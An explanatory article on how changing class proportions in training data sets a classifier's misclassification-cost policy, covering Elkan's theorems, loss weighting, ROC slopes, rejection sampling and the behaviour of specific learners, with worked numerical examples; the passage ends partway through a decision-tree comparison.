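# Setting a classifier's policy by changing class proportions in its training data: how it matches misclassification costs, and where it fails

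## What does it mean to put a policy into a classifier through its training data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to mark card payments as fraudulent or legitimate, and hospitals use them to mark chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. Engineers usually build a classifier from past cases whose outcomes they already know, called the training data, rather than writing its rules by hand. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in those cases that separate one class from another. When there are only two classes, the one people are looking for (fraud, pneumonia) is by convention called the positive class, and a classifier "flags" a case when it predicts the case is positive. The base rate is the share of positives in the real population.

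Classifiers make mistakes, and with two classes there are two ways to go wrong. A false positive is a case that the classifier flags although it is really negative. A false negative is a positive case that the classifier misses. A confusion table counts both by setting the predicted classes against the actual ones. Here is one for 1,000 invented cases with a base rate of 10 percent:

| | Actually positive | Actually negative | Total |
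|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 850 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The classifier finds 60 of the 100 positives and misses 40, and it wrongly flags 50 of the 900 negatives. It gets 910 cases right, an accuracy of 91 percent, which is only slightly better than the 90 percent a program would get by flagging nobody.

### A policy as an exchange rate

Suppose the engineers loosen this classifier so that it flags more readily. It now finds 85 of the positives and misses only 15, but it wrongly flags 200 negatives instead of 50. That is 25 fewer misses and 150 more false alarms, or six more false alarms for each miss avoided. The 1,000 cases can't settle whether this trade is worthwhile, because that depends on what happens after a flag and after a miss. Six false alarms per miss avoided may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second X-ray, but people will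 disagree if it leads to closer supervision by a probation officer.

A policy here is an answer to that question, expressed as a cost ratio, which is the number of false positives someone will accept to avoid one false negative. Someone with a cost ratio of ten should prefer the looser setting, because 200 false positives plus ten times 15 false negatives comes to 350, against 450 for the original. Someone with a cost ratio of two should keep the original, at 130 against 230. The two settings are equally good at a cost ratio of six. The cost ratio is easy to confuse with the error ratio, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of false negatives. The error ratio is 1.25 at the original setting and about 13 at the looser one. People choose a cost ratio beforehand but can only count an error ratio afterwards, and the two need not be equal.

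*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that for two classes one number determines every decision, even though each of the table's four cells can have its own cost or benefit. This number is how much worse it is to miss a positive than to flag it, divided by how much worse it is to flag a negative than to leave it alone. The costs need not be money, but they must be measured from a common baseline. Elkan's example of getting this wrong is a public dataset on German bank loans, whose cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. Refusing any applicant leaves the bank's money where it was, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. The error makes any total of the bank's gains and losses wrong, but the ratio is five to one whether or not the table is corrected.

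A classifier trained for accuracy has a policy even if its engineer never chose one. Training for accuracy minimises the number of errors, which gives every error the same weight. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe this as an implicit assumption of most of the original learning algorithms, and give missed cancers and missed bombs at airports as counterexamples. Researchers also assume equal costs when they rank finished classifiers by misclassification error, as Mease, Wyner and Buja point out in *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation*.

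The effect is strongest when positives are rare. In *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101* (2000), Provost considered data in which 99 percent of cases belong to one class. A classifier that gives every case the majority label is then 99 percent accurate, which most algorithms will struggle to beat on a realistic problem. Provost called this behaviour "the intelligent thing to do" under the assumptions built into the algorithm. But people building a fraud detector don't want one that never flags fraud, and few people who train for accuracy actually hold the one-to-one policy that comes with it.

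### Where an engineer can set another rate

We can introduce a different exchange rate after, during or before training. The examples that follow use the 1,000 cases above and a cost ratio of ten.

Many classifiers compute the probability that a case is positive and flag the case if that probability exceeds a decision threshold, normally one half. An engineer can change the threshold without changing the rest of the classifier. Suppose a missed positive costs 10 times as much as a false alarm. If a case is positive with probability *p*, leaving it alone has an expected cost of 10*p* and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/11, so the classifier should flag every case above about 9 percent. More generally, a threshold *t* implies a cost ratio of (1 − *t*)/*t*, so anyone who knows the threshold can work out the policy, provided the probabilities are sound.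 A threshold of one half implies a ratio of one, which is the accuracy policy. Medical researchers routinely interpret thresholds this way. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a 2026 study, a threshold of 0.05 for sending a sample to further review means counting a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a threshold of 0.30 means counting it as about 2.33 times as bad.

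Loss weights apply during training. A learning algorithm adjusts its model to reduce the loss, which is the total penalty over the training cases, and the engineer multiplies the penalty for errors on positive cases by ten.

The remaining place to set the policy is the training data. The engineer changes the mix of cases the algorithm learns from and leaves the algorithm and the threshold alone. The share of each class in that mix is the training prior, and deliberately making it differ from the base rate is called prior shifting. The engineer can oversample the positives by including ten copies of each, which gives 1,000 positives and 900 negatives. The engineer can also undersample the negatives by keeping a random tenth of them, which gives 100 positives and 90 negatives. Either way, positives make up about 53 percent of the training data, although they are still 10 percent of cases in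 the real world. Some programs also accept the new proportions as a setting, without copying or deleting cases. In theory, all of these changes lead to the same decisions as each other and as changing the threshold or the weights.

Editing a classifier's threshold is easier than rebuilding its dataset, but Ling and Sheng give a practical reason to resample instead. Moving the threshold works only if the classifier produces good probabilities, or at least ranks the cases in the right order. Some popular algorithms of the time did this badly because they were designed only to produce correct labels. Resampling doesn't require good probabilities or rankings. The engineer prepares the data, runs any algorithm on it unmodified, and uses the resulting labels. The drawback is that the rate is fixed once training ends, so changing it requires retraining.

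Both training-based methods are now widely used. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers in high-stakes settings frequently train models with asymmetric penalties, either by weighting the loss or by resampling the data. Its running example is a pneumonia detector with an exchange rate of 99 to 1.

### From altered priors to common practice

Class proportions have been used for this purpose since at least 1984, when Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published *Classification and Regression Trees*. A classification tree sorts cases by a series of questions (is the patient over 62? is the tumour above grade 2?). At each step the algorithm picks the question that splits the cases into the purest groups, meaning those in which one class dominates.

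The book gave two methods for bringing unequal costs into that choice. Therneau and Atkinson (1997) explain both in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning*, the guide to rpart, a program that implements many of the book's ideas. One method puts the costs into the Gini index, a standard measure of how mixed a group is. This achieves nothing with two classes, because the formula adds the two costs together, so costs of ten and one produce the same tree as costs of one and ten. The other method is altered priors. The program multiplies each class's share by the cost of misclassifying a member of that class, rescales the shares to add up to one, and then chooses its questions as if the classes occurred in those proportions. In the invented data, with a cost ratio of ten, the positives' share becomes 1.0/1.9, the same 53 percent that copying or deleting cases would give. Therneau and Atkinson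 describe altered priors as exact for two classes, and rpart offered only this method.

The method is still in use. Therneau and Atkinson's *Recursive Partitioning and Regression Trees* (2026), the current manual for rpart, describes the program as an implementation of most of the 1984 book. By default, rpart takes its priors from the observed class frequencies and counts all errors equally, which is the one-to-one policy. Commercial packages also have the setting, but not always with the same default. Minitab, a statistics package, gives every class an equal prior unless the user chooses otherwise, according to its help page *Specify the prior probabilities and misclassification costs for CART® Classification*.

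Other researchers applied the idea to the training data as a whole instead of to tree-building formulas. In *Inducing Cost-Sensitive Trees via Instance Weighting* (1998), Ting weighted each training case in proportion to the cost of misclassifying it, and showed that this weight equals the altered prior of the case's class divided by the class's original prior. Weighting a case this way has the same effect as copying it.

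By 2000 the practice was common. Margineantu (2000) wrote in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?* that the procedure applied most often to data with a rare class was to change the class frequencies in proportion to costs. A contributor to KDnuggets (2001), a newsletter for practitioners, gave the rule of thumb that if one error is twice as bad as the other, the rare class should be oversampled until the class ratio is twice what it was. The contributor added that in an ideal world this would never be necessary. Elkan also called rebalancing the most common way to make a standard algorithm take costs into account, but added that nobody had yet published the general formula for doing it correctly. Breiman and colleagues had used a special case of the formula.

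### Policy or repair

Many engineers change class proportions without any ratio of misclassification costs in mind. They do it because one class is rare and they believe that learning algorithms work badly on lopsided data. Researchers call this problem class imbalance and treat it as a technical obstacle to remove before the main work. Correcting imbalance and setting a policy are easy to confuse because both involve the same operation on the data. Drummond and Holte pointed out in *Exploiting the Cost (In)sensitivity of Decision Tree Splitting Criteria* that raising the cost of errors on the rare class can counteract imbalance, and that deliberately imbalancing the training set can make an algorithm sensitive to costs.

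An engineer who is setting a policy starts from a cost ratio and works out the class proportions from it, which may be even or very uneven. Someone correcting class imbalance usually aims for equal classes without stating any costs. But with a base rate of 10 percent, equal classes imply a cost ratio of nine to one, even if nobody intended it.

In *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000), Japkowicz used resampling only to repair the effects of class imbalance, with no error costs in the design. Japkowicz trained small neural networks on 125 artificial problems that varied in difficulty, amount of training data and degree of imbalance, from sixteen to one down to even. Imbalance did not affect the error rate on the easiest problems. On harder ones, the error rate rose with imbalance, and equalizing the class sizes by random copying or deletion generally lowered it. But the test data had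 equal numbers of positives and negatives, so resampling also made the training data resemble the test data, and the standard network kept its threshold at one half. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement a different threshold alone would have achieved.

Provost made this complaint about the field in general at the same workshop. Study after study showed that imbalance was a problem and then "solved" it by resampling, without asking whether a correctly set threshold would have been enough. Provost considered it an open question whether resampling has a real benefit to learning. Resampling can also be legitimate for reasons unrelated to the relative harm of errors. If the training data contain too few positives only because of how they were collected, resampling to match the population corrects a mistake. Sometimes the rare class has too few examples to learn from, which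 Ling and Sheng class as a shortage of data rather than imbalance. Resampling is a weak remedy for that, because copying cases adds no information and deleting them removes some.

*Balancing the Scales* (2025) shows that training with unequal costs for errors on the two classes can favour a less accurate label. If cases of a certain kind are positive slightly less than half the time, the most accurate label for them is negative, but a loss that counts missed positives more heavily can still favour positive. More data won't change this, because the label that minimises the loss is different from the one that maximises accuracy. This is a defect for an engineer who only wants accuracy, but it is the intended effect when a missed positive costs more than a false positive.

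The size of an adjustment does not show which purpose it was meant to serve. Autor and colleagues say that the importance of catching pneumonia, its rarity in the data, or both could justify their 99-to-1 weighting.

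## Why does changing class proportions have the same effect as changing error costs?

Suppose the 1,000 invented cases are people, 100 of them positive and 900 negative, and the chosen cost ratio is five, so one false negative counts as much as five false positives. Fifty of these people look identical to the classifier, and ten of the fifty are positive. Flagging all fifty produces 40 false positives, while flagging none produces ten false negatives, which count as 50. Flagging them is therefore better under this policy, but a learning algorithm that maximises accuracy will not flag them, because most of them are negative.

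If the engineer now deletes four out of every five negatives at random before training, the group shrinks to ten positives and about eight negatives, and the same algorithm flags everyone in it. In another group of 100 look-alikes with 15 positives, flagging costs 85 and not flagging costs 75, so the policy is not to flag. After the deletion, this group has 15 positives and about 17 negatives, and the algorithm flags no one in it. Both decisions minimize cost, even though the engineer never gave the algorithm the costs.

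To see that this works for every group, we need to know what threshold the costs imply and how much the deletion changes each person's probability.

### From four costs to one threshold

Ling and Sheng write FP and FN for the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and TP and TN for the costs of correctly flagging a positive and correctly leaving a negative alone. A benefit counts as a negative cost. If a person is positive with probability *p*, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)FP + *p*TP, and not flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)TN + *p*FN. Flagging is at least as good when

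(1 − *p*)(FP − TN) ≤ *p*(FN − TP)

The two sides are equal at the threshold

*p\** = (FP − TN) / (FP − TN + FN − TP)

If correct decisions cost nothing, TN and TP disappear, and dividing top and bottom by FP leaves *p\** = 1/(1 + cost ratio). With a cost ratio of five, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7 percent, between the groups at 20 and 15 percent.

The formula assumes that a wrong decision always costs more than the right one, so FP exceeds TN and FN exceeds TP. Elkan calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. If it cost less to flag people than to leave them alone, for negatives as well as positives, the best policy would be to flag everybody, which doesn't require a classifier.

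The formula depends only on the ratio of two cost differences, so the four costs reduce to one number. Multiplying all four costs by the same amount, as when converting dollars to cents, changes no decision. Adding a constant to both costs for positives, or to both costs for negatives, also changes no decision, because the classifier's output doesn't affect a person's actual class. Elkan considered only adding the same constant to all four costs. With scaling, that leaves two free numbers in the table, and Elkan remarked on the apparent contradiction with a threshold that depends on one. Ling and Sheng use a separate constant for each class, which removes the extra number.

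It also explains why the German loan table gives the right threshold in spite of its mistake. Here a positive is an applicant who would default, and flagging means refusing the loan:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Published table: refuse | 0 | 1 |
| Published table: lend | 5 | 0 |
| Corrected table: refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected table: lend | 5 | −1 |

The correction subtracts 1 from both entries for applicants who would repay, which leaves the threshold at 1/6 but changes the totals. Elkan compared a bank that has one customer of each of the four types with a bank whose four customers all borrow and repay. The first bank loses 5 on the default and earns 1 on the good loan, for a net loss of 4. The second earns 4, so the difference is 8. The published table gives costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6, because it adds a charge of 1 for every good customer and the second bank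 has two more of them.

A mistake about the baseline does change decisions if it affects the two entries for a class differently. Suppose a bank records a cost of 1 for the lost profit when it refuses a good customer, and also records a gain of 1 for the profit when it lends to one. It has counted the same profit twice, so FP − TN is 2 instead of 1. The cost ratio falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 2/7, or about 29 percent, so the bank will lend to many people it should refuse.

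Tables like the published one are still in use. A worked example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, tunes a decision threshold to the German five-to-one costs. A loan table in SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Cost-Sensitive Learning* has the same inconsistency. Its costs are 10 for refusing a good customer and 1,000 for lending to a defaulter, so the threshold is 10/1,010 and the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above about 1 percent.

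### What a new base rate does to a probability

The effect of deleting negatives is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1/4. Write *b* for the base rate and *x* for everything the classifier can observe about a person. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, then takes the form

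odds that the person is positive = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (frequency of *x* among positives)/(frequency of *x* among negatives)

The first factor is the odds before considering the person's features, which are 1/9 here. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common those features are among positives than among negatives. The group of fifty contains 10 percent of all the positives (ten of 100) and 4.4 percent of all the negatives (40 of 900), so its likelihood ratio is 2.25. Multiplying 1/9 by 2.25 gives odds of 1/4, which is equivalent to the 20 percent probability we started with.

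Randomly deleting negatives changes only the first factor. With 180 negatives left, the odds before looking rise from 1/9 to 5/9. The deletion removes the same share of negatives everywhere, so the group still contains 4.4 percent of them and its likelihood ratio is still 2.25. The group's odds are now 5/9 × 2.25 = 1.25, a probability of 55.6 percent.

Everyone else's odds also rise by a factor of five. Someone with a probability of 15 percent goes from odds of 15/85 to 15/17, which is a probability of 46.9 percent, still below one half. Someone with a probability of 1/6 goes from odds of 1/5 to 1, which is a probability of one half. The people stay in the same order, but the learner's fixed cut-off now falls at a different place among them.

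The factor of five is the change in the ratio of positives to negatives, which went from 1/9 to 5/9. The positives' share of the data rose only about 3.6 times, from 10 percent to 35.7 percent. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, warn against confusing the two. If the natural ratio is one to five and the engineer trains on equal numbers, the correct factor is five, but dividing the shares (one half by one sixth) gives three.

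Weiss and Provost, by contrast, varied the class proportions to learn better trees. They regarded the inflated probabilities as a bias and corrected it. On 26 datasets, trees grown from balanced data made 10.6 percent fewer errors with the correction than without it.

### Elkan's two theorems

Elkan's second theorem is the same rule written in probabilities. If a person is positive with probability *p* in a population with base rate *b*, a person with the same features in a population with base rate *b′* is positive with probability

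*p′* = *b′*(*p* − *pb*) / (*b* − *pb* + *b′p* − *bb′*)

With *p* = 0.2, *b* = 0.1 and *b′* = 0.357, the numerator is 0.0643 and the denominator is 0.1157, which gives 55.6 percent again. The formula also works in reverse, converting inflated scores back into real probabilities.

The first theorem gives the engineer the number of negatives to use. To get the decisions of a target threshold *p\** from a learner that applies a threshold *p*₀ to its own output, multiply the number of negatives by

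[*p\**/(1 − *p\**)] × [(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀]

Elkan proves the formula by way of the second theorem and warns that the proof is not as simple as the formula, but it takes only a few lines using odds. A person exactly at the target threshold has odds of *p\**/(1 − *p\**). The new training data must change those odds to *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀), so that this person falls exactly on the learner's threshold, *p*₀. Multiplying the number of negatives by *k* divides everybody's odds by *k*, so *k* must be the first odds divided by the second, which is the formula.

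Most learners flag cases at a probability of one half, so the second bracket is usually 1 and can be ignored. In the example the first bracket is (1/6)/(5/6), or 1/5, so 900 negatives become 180, and the training prior is 100/280, or 35.7 percent. If the learner flagged at 0.3 instead, the second bracket would be 7/3 and the engineer would keep 420 negatives, because a lower threshold already flags more cases.

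Elkan stresses the direction of the theorem, which is easy to get backwards. An engineer who swaps the two thresholds multiplies the number of negatives by five instead of dividing it by five, and trains on 4,500 of them. The resulting classifier flags only people whose real probability is above 5/6. That threshold is right for someone who thinks a false positive is five times as bad as a miss, which is the reverse of the intended policy.

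The theorem doesn't specify whether to delete negatives, weight them or copy positives. Elkan states it in terms of negatives because positives are usually the rare class, and an engineer will want to keep them all without copying any.

### Loss weights give the same total

Suppose a classifier misses a fraction *m* of the positives and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the negatives. On the original data, with 100 positives and 900 negatives, a loss weight of five on the positives gives a total penalty of 5 × 100*m* + 900*f*, or 500*m* + 900*f*. With five copies of each positive, the unweighted number of errors is also 500*m* + 900*f*. With the original positives but only 180 negatives, it is 100*m* + 180*f*, one fifth as much. A classifier that minimizes one of these totals therefore minimizes all three.

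The same holds for averages. Divide by the number of cases, and the weighted loss on the original data is 0.5*m* + 0.9*f*, while the error rate on the reduced data is 0.357*m* + 0.643*f*. The first is always 1.4 times the second. In general, for a cost ratio *r*,

weighted loss at base rate *b* = (*rb* + 1 − *b*) × unweighted loss at training prior *b′*, where *b′* = *rb*/(*rb* + 1 − *b*)

The bracket doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can't affect which classifier is best. The identity also holds for any loss function if *m* and *f* are replaced by the average loss on positives and on negatives.

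Loss weights therefore distort predicted probabilities as much as deletion does. Autor and colleagues derive what a classifier should predict under class weights, for loss functions that, without weights, are smallest when the prediction equals the true probability. It should multiply each class's probability by that class's weight, then rescale the results to add up to one. For someone whose true probability is 20 percent, a weight of five on that class and one on the other gives 1.0/(1.0 + 0.8), or 55.6 percent. They note that a change of base rate is the special case in which each class's weight is its new share divided by its old share. In the example, those weights are 3.57 and 0.714, a ratio of five to one.

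The methods differ on a finite dataset. Including every positive five times gives exactly the weighted total. Deleting negatives at random gives a fifth of that total only on average, because a particular draw may remove too many negatives of one kind.

### The base rate and the cost ratio work as one number

The ROC plot, a standard plot of classifier performance, shows the trade-off between the two errors. Each classifier is a point, with the share of negatives wrongly flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of positives found on the vertical axis. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett) draws straight lines through points that have the same expected cost. The slope of these lines is the ratio of negatives to positives, divided by the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. In the paper's example, negatives outnumber positives five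 to one, so the slope is 5 if the errors are equally bad and 1/5 if a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

For our 1,000 people the slope is 9/5, or 1.8. Flagging another 1 percent of the negatives adds nine false positives, so it is worth doing only if it also finds at least another 1.8 percent of the positives, which is 1.8 people, each counting five times as much as a false positive. The looser setting of the invented classifier found another 25 percent of the positives by flagging another 16.7 percent of the negatives, a slope of only 1.5. At a cost ratio of five, the original setting is therefore better, with a total cost of 250 against 275.

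The slope is also 1.8 on the reduced data, with 180 negatives, 100 positives and equal costs, and for a population with a base rate of 1 percent and a cost ratio of 55. All three situations call for the same decisions about the same features because the slope depends only on the product of the class odds and the cost ratio. The slope is one over that product, which is 1/9 × 5 in the original data.

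The same 1.8 is also the threshold on the likelihood ratio. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) computes it by multiplying the imbalance ratio (nine negatives per positive) by the relative cost of a false positive (one fifth). The likelihood ratio is 2.25 for the group at 20 percent, which is above the threshold, and about 1.59 for the group at 15 percent, which is below it.

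*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives a formal version of this symmetry. If a false positive costs *c* and a false negative costs 1 − *c*, swapping the base rate and 1 − *c* doesn't change how much the observed features reduce the decision-maker's expected cost. Drummond and Holte say that doubling the prior of the positives has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. This is exact when "doubling" applies to the odds. Raising the prior from 10 percent to 20 percent multiplies the odds by 2.25.

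Drummond and Holte also use the slopes to find the cost ratios at which a classifier is useful. A classifier that correctly labels 70 percent of each class misses 30 positives and wrongly flags 270 negatives among our 1,000 people. Flagging nobody is better unless a miss is at least 3.9 times as bad as a false positive, and flagging everybody is better once a miss is more than 21 times as bad. At a one-to-one policy, the classifier is therefore worse than flagging nobody, even though it is far better than guessing.

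Because only the product matters, a change in the base rate after training has the same effect as a change of policy. Suppose the share of positives in the population rises from 10 to 20 percent and nobody retrains the classifier. It still flags people whose likelihood ratio is above 1.8, but with only four negatives to each positive, that threshold is now right for a cost ratio of 4/1.8, or about 2.2. The classifier therefore gives missed positives less weight than before, although nobody chose that change. An engineer who wants to keep the original policy has to correct for the new base rate, either in the scores or in the training data.

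### What the derivation assumes

The likelihood ratio stayed at 2.25 because the deletion left the mix of cases within each class unchanged. Drummond and Holte note that copying every case of a class the same number of times preserves this mix exactly, and that random deletion preserves it approximately. Choosing cases by a rule can reduce the randomness, but Elkan warns that it introduces bias if the rule is related to some property of the cases. For instance, an engineer who deletes the oldest records to save space will have few old negatives left.

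Deleting negatives unevenly can produce the planned training prior but the wrong policy. Suppose the 900 negatives are split equally between two districts, and the engineer keeps 10 percent of them in the first district and 30 percent in the second. That leaves 45 + 135 = 180 negatives, and the training prior is 35.7 percent, as planned. But the odds of a positive rise tenfold in the first district and only 3.3-fold in the second. If the classifier can tell the districts apart, its threshold on real probabilities is 9 percent in the first and 23 percent in the second. It will flag a person whose real probability is 15 percent in the first district but not one whose real probability is 20 percent in the second. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) proves a related result. Selective sampling shifts the log odds by an amount that depends on the selection rates, and it is certain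 to preserve the correct ranking only among cases with the same shift.

Researchers have disagreed about how often the condition holds when the base rate changes by itself. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that it is unreasonable to rely on it if a class contains subclasses that grow at different rates, or if the observed features cause the class. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, recount Webb and Ting's example of a golfer who plays only when free and when conditions are pleasant. If the golfer starts playing more often, the weather or the golfer's schedule has changed, so the days without golf probably look different too.

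Fawcett and Flach accepted this for domains where the features cause the class, but replied that in many others the class causes the features. During an epidemic, more people are infected, but an infected person has the same symptoms as before. They conceded that subclasses are a problem even in domains where the class causes the features. Mobile-phone fraudsters come in several kinds, and one kind may multiply faster than the rest.

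This dispute has little bearing on the training step, because an engineer who samples at random within each class keeps its mix of cases the same, whichever way causation runs. The dispute does matter for the correction to a new base rate, which is safe for the epidemic and doubtful for the golfer. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) restricts its own correction to settings like the epidemic. It notes that the other kind often involves predicting when an event will happen, and that such problems need different methods. Forecasts of whether a person will commit a crime seem closer to the golfer than to the epidemic.

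The derivation also assumes that the learner recovers true probabilities, since Elkan's theorems are about those and not about any algorithm's estimates of them. In practice, a weaker condition is enough. Flores and colleagues point out that a score supports the best decisions at a given threshold as long as each person's score and true probability fall on the same side of it. In the example, a learner trained on the reduced data has to score people above one half if their real chance is more than 1/6. Confusing 60 percent with 90 percent would not change any decisions. But the learner does have to respond to the new proportions, and Elkan doubted that the standard decision-tree and Bayesian methods of the time would respond much.

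### Costs that differ from case to case

The remaining assumption is that all misses have the same cost and all false positives have the same cost. This is untrue of card fraud, where both costs depend on the size of the payment. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer, approving a fraudulent payment of *x* dollars loses *x*, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of *x*. Compared with the right decision, a miss therefore costs 20 + *x* dollars and a false positive costs 20 + 0.02*x* dollars. For a $10 payment, the ratio of these costs is about 1.5, and the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above 40 percent. For a $1,000 payment, the ratio is 25.5 and the threshold is under 4 percent, so no single training prior can fit both payments.

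Zadrozny, Langford and Abe extended the method to such costs in 2003, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*. Their procedure, which Ling and Sheng describe, is called rejection sampling. The engineer works out for each training case how much more the wrong decision would cost than the right one, and picks a number *Z* at least as large as the largest of these costs. The engineer then goes through the data once, keeps each case with a probability equal to its cost divided by *Z*, and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. With Elkan's costs and *Z* = 1,000, four payments would fare as follows:

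| Payment | Extra cost of a wrong decision | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, $980 | $1,000 | 100% |
| Fraudulent, $80 | $100 | 10% |
| Legitimate, $500 | $30 | 3% |
| Legitimate, $100 | $22 | 2.2% |

A case that is ten times as costly to get wrong is ten times as likely to be kept in the new data. The expected error rate on the new data therefore equals the expected cost on the original data divided by the average cost per case, so a classifier that minimises one also minimises the other. This is the loss-weight identity again. In the example of 1,000 people, the average cost is (100 × 5 + 900 × 1)/1,000 = 1.4, as before. With *Z* = 5, the procedure keeps every positive and about a fifth of the negatives, so Elkan's 180 negatives are a special case of this procedure.

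Drawing cases in proportion to their cost and putting each one back would produce the same mix, but with duplicates. Zadrozny and colleagues found that these led to overfitting, in which the classifier learned peculiarities of the repeated cases. Rejection sampling uses no case twice, but it leaves a much smaller dataset. One very large fraud raises *Z* and lowers every other case's chance of being kept. To compensate, their method, Costing, repeats the draw several times, trains a classifier on each sample, and combines the results.

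The alternative, which Elkan recommends when costs vary, is to leave the training data alone, estimate the probability of fraud, and compute a separate threshold for each payment. The second half of scikit-learn's example also covers card fraud with costs that depend on the amount. Computing a separate threshold requires knowing the cost at the time of the decision. A bank knows the size of a payment before approving it, but a hospital may learn only afterwards what a missed diagnosis cost. Rejection sampling requires only the costs of past cases.

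*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of training with case-by-case costs on images, text and tables. It also cites an earlier explanation that weighting individual cases may do nothing for a fully trained neural network, because the effect of the weights disappears if the network can separate the classes in its training data perfectly.

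## Do real learning algorithms behave as the theory says?

Elkan's theorems give the correct boundary between flagged and unflagged cases if a learner recovers true probabilities. Real learners only approximate those probabilities, and they do so differently, so the same change to the training data can move one learner's boundary to the right place and barely move another's. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below keep the earlier cost ratio of five and the training set of 100 positives and 900 negatives, from which the engineer deletes all but 180 negatives.

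### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes applies Bayes' rule almost literally. It counts how often each feature value occurs among the positives and among the negatives, and multiplies the frequencies for each class as if the features were independent within it. It divides the product for the positives by the product for the negatives to get a likelihood ratio, then multiplies that by the ratio of positives to negatives in the training data. Only this last factor depends on the class proportions. *Instance weighting versus threshold adjusting for cost-sensitive classification* (Zhao, 2007) shows that weighting the cases by their costs therefore gives exactly the same rule as moving the threshold, provided the learner takes its frequencies straight from the counts.

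The rule can still be wrong, because naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice when two features overlap. Suppose the data contain one informative feature and an exact copy of it. Someone with a true probability of 15 percent has a likelihood ratio of 1.59, but naive Bayes squares it and gets 2.52. On the reduced data, the odds become 5/9 × 2.52 = 1.4, a probability of 58 percent, so the classifier flags someone who should not be flagged under the policy.

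Elkan notes that naive Bayes scores are usually too extreme but tend to rank people correctly. So it is better to leave the data unchanged and find the threshold by testing different values on cases with known outcomes. In this example, the right threshold on the original data is about 26 percent instead of 16.7 percent. Changing the number of negatives and using a threshold of one half would not find it.

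### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models the logarithm of a person's odds as an intercept plus each feature multiplied by a slope. Deleting four fifths of the negatives multiplies everyone's odds by five, which adds log 5, or about 1.61, to their log odds. If this linear model is correct, the intercept rises by 1.61 and the slopes stay the same, apart from sampling noise. An engineer could get the same classifier by adding 1.61 to the intercept by hand.

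If the true relationship is curved, the slopes move too. The algorithm then has to settle for the line that fits best overall, and the best line depends on which people count most in the fit. Here are the 1,000 people again, with a single feature that takes three values:

| Feature value | Positives | Negatives | Real probability | Fitted on original data | Fitted on reduced data, converted back |
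|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 630 | 6.7% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 35 | 265 | 11.7% | 17.6% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 44.6% | 37.7% |

The true log odds rise slowly between groups 0 and 1 and steeply between groups 1 and 2, so no straight line fits all three groups. On the original data, the best slope is 1.33, and the model wrongly puts the middle group above the threshold of 16.7 percent. On the reduced data, the slope falls to 1.13, and the model correctly puts the middle group just below the threshold. Moving the threshold on the original model gives 270 false positives and 45 misses, for a total cost of 495. Prior shifting gives 5 false positives and 80 misses, for a total cost of 405.

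This happens because a group influences the line most when it is large and its probability is close to one half. The deletion raises the middle group's probability from 12 to 40 percent and the top group's from 80 to 95 percent. The line then fits the middle group better and the top group worse. The worse fit does no harm because the top group is far above the threshold either way. Prior shifting thus improves the fit for the people whose classification is in doubt. A model with a separate term for each feature value would fit all three groups exactly, and then both methods would cost 405.

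### Trees: labels, questions and pruning

New class proportions can change which class a classification tree assigns to each leaf (a final group of cases), which tests it uses to split the cases, and which branches it removes afterwards.

The labels of a decision tree's leaves behave as the theory says, but only in leaves that contain both classes. A leaf with only positives or only negatives gets the same label whatever the class proportions are, so if a tree is grown until all its leaves are pure, changing the proportions can affect it only by changing its splits.

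Whether the questions change depends on the formula for impurity. For a branch with *a* positives and *b* negatives, the Gini index contributes 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*) to the total that the algorithm tries to minimize. A less common formula contributes 2√(*ab*). Drummond and Holte call it DKM, after the initials of Dietterich, Kearns and Mansour, who proposed it for growing trees. Suppose the algorithm has to choose between two questions. Question A picks out a small group that is mostly positive, and question B picks out a large group that contains nearly all the positives:

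| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Branch richer in positives | 40 positives, 10 negatives | 90 positives, 300 negatives |
| Other branch | 60 positives, 890 negatives | 10 positives, 600 negatives |
| Gini total, original data | 128 | 158 |
| Gini total, reduced data | 94 | 90 |
| DKM total, original data | 502 | 484 |
| DKM total, reduced data | 225 | 216 |

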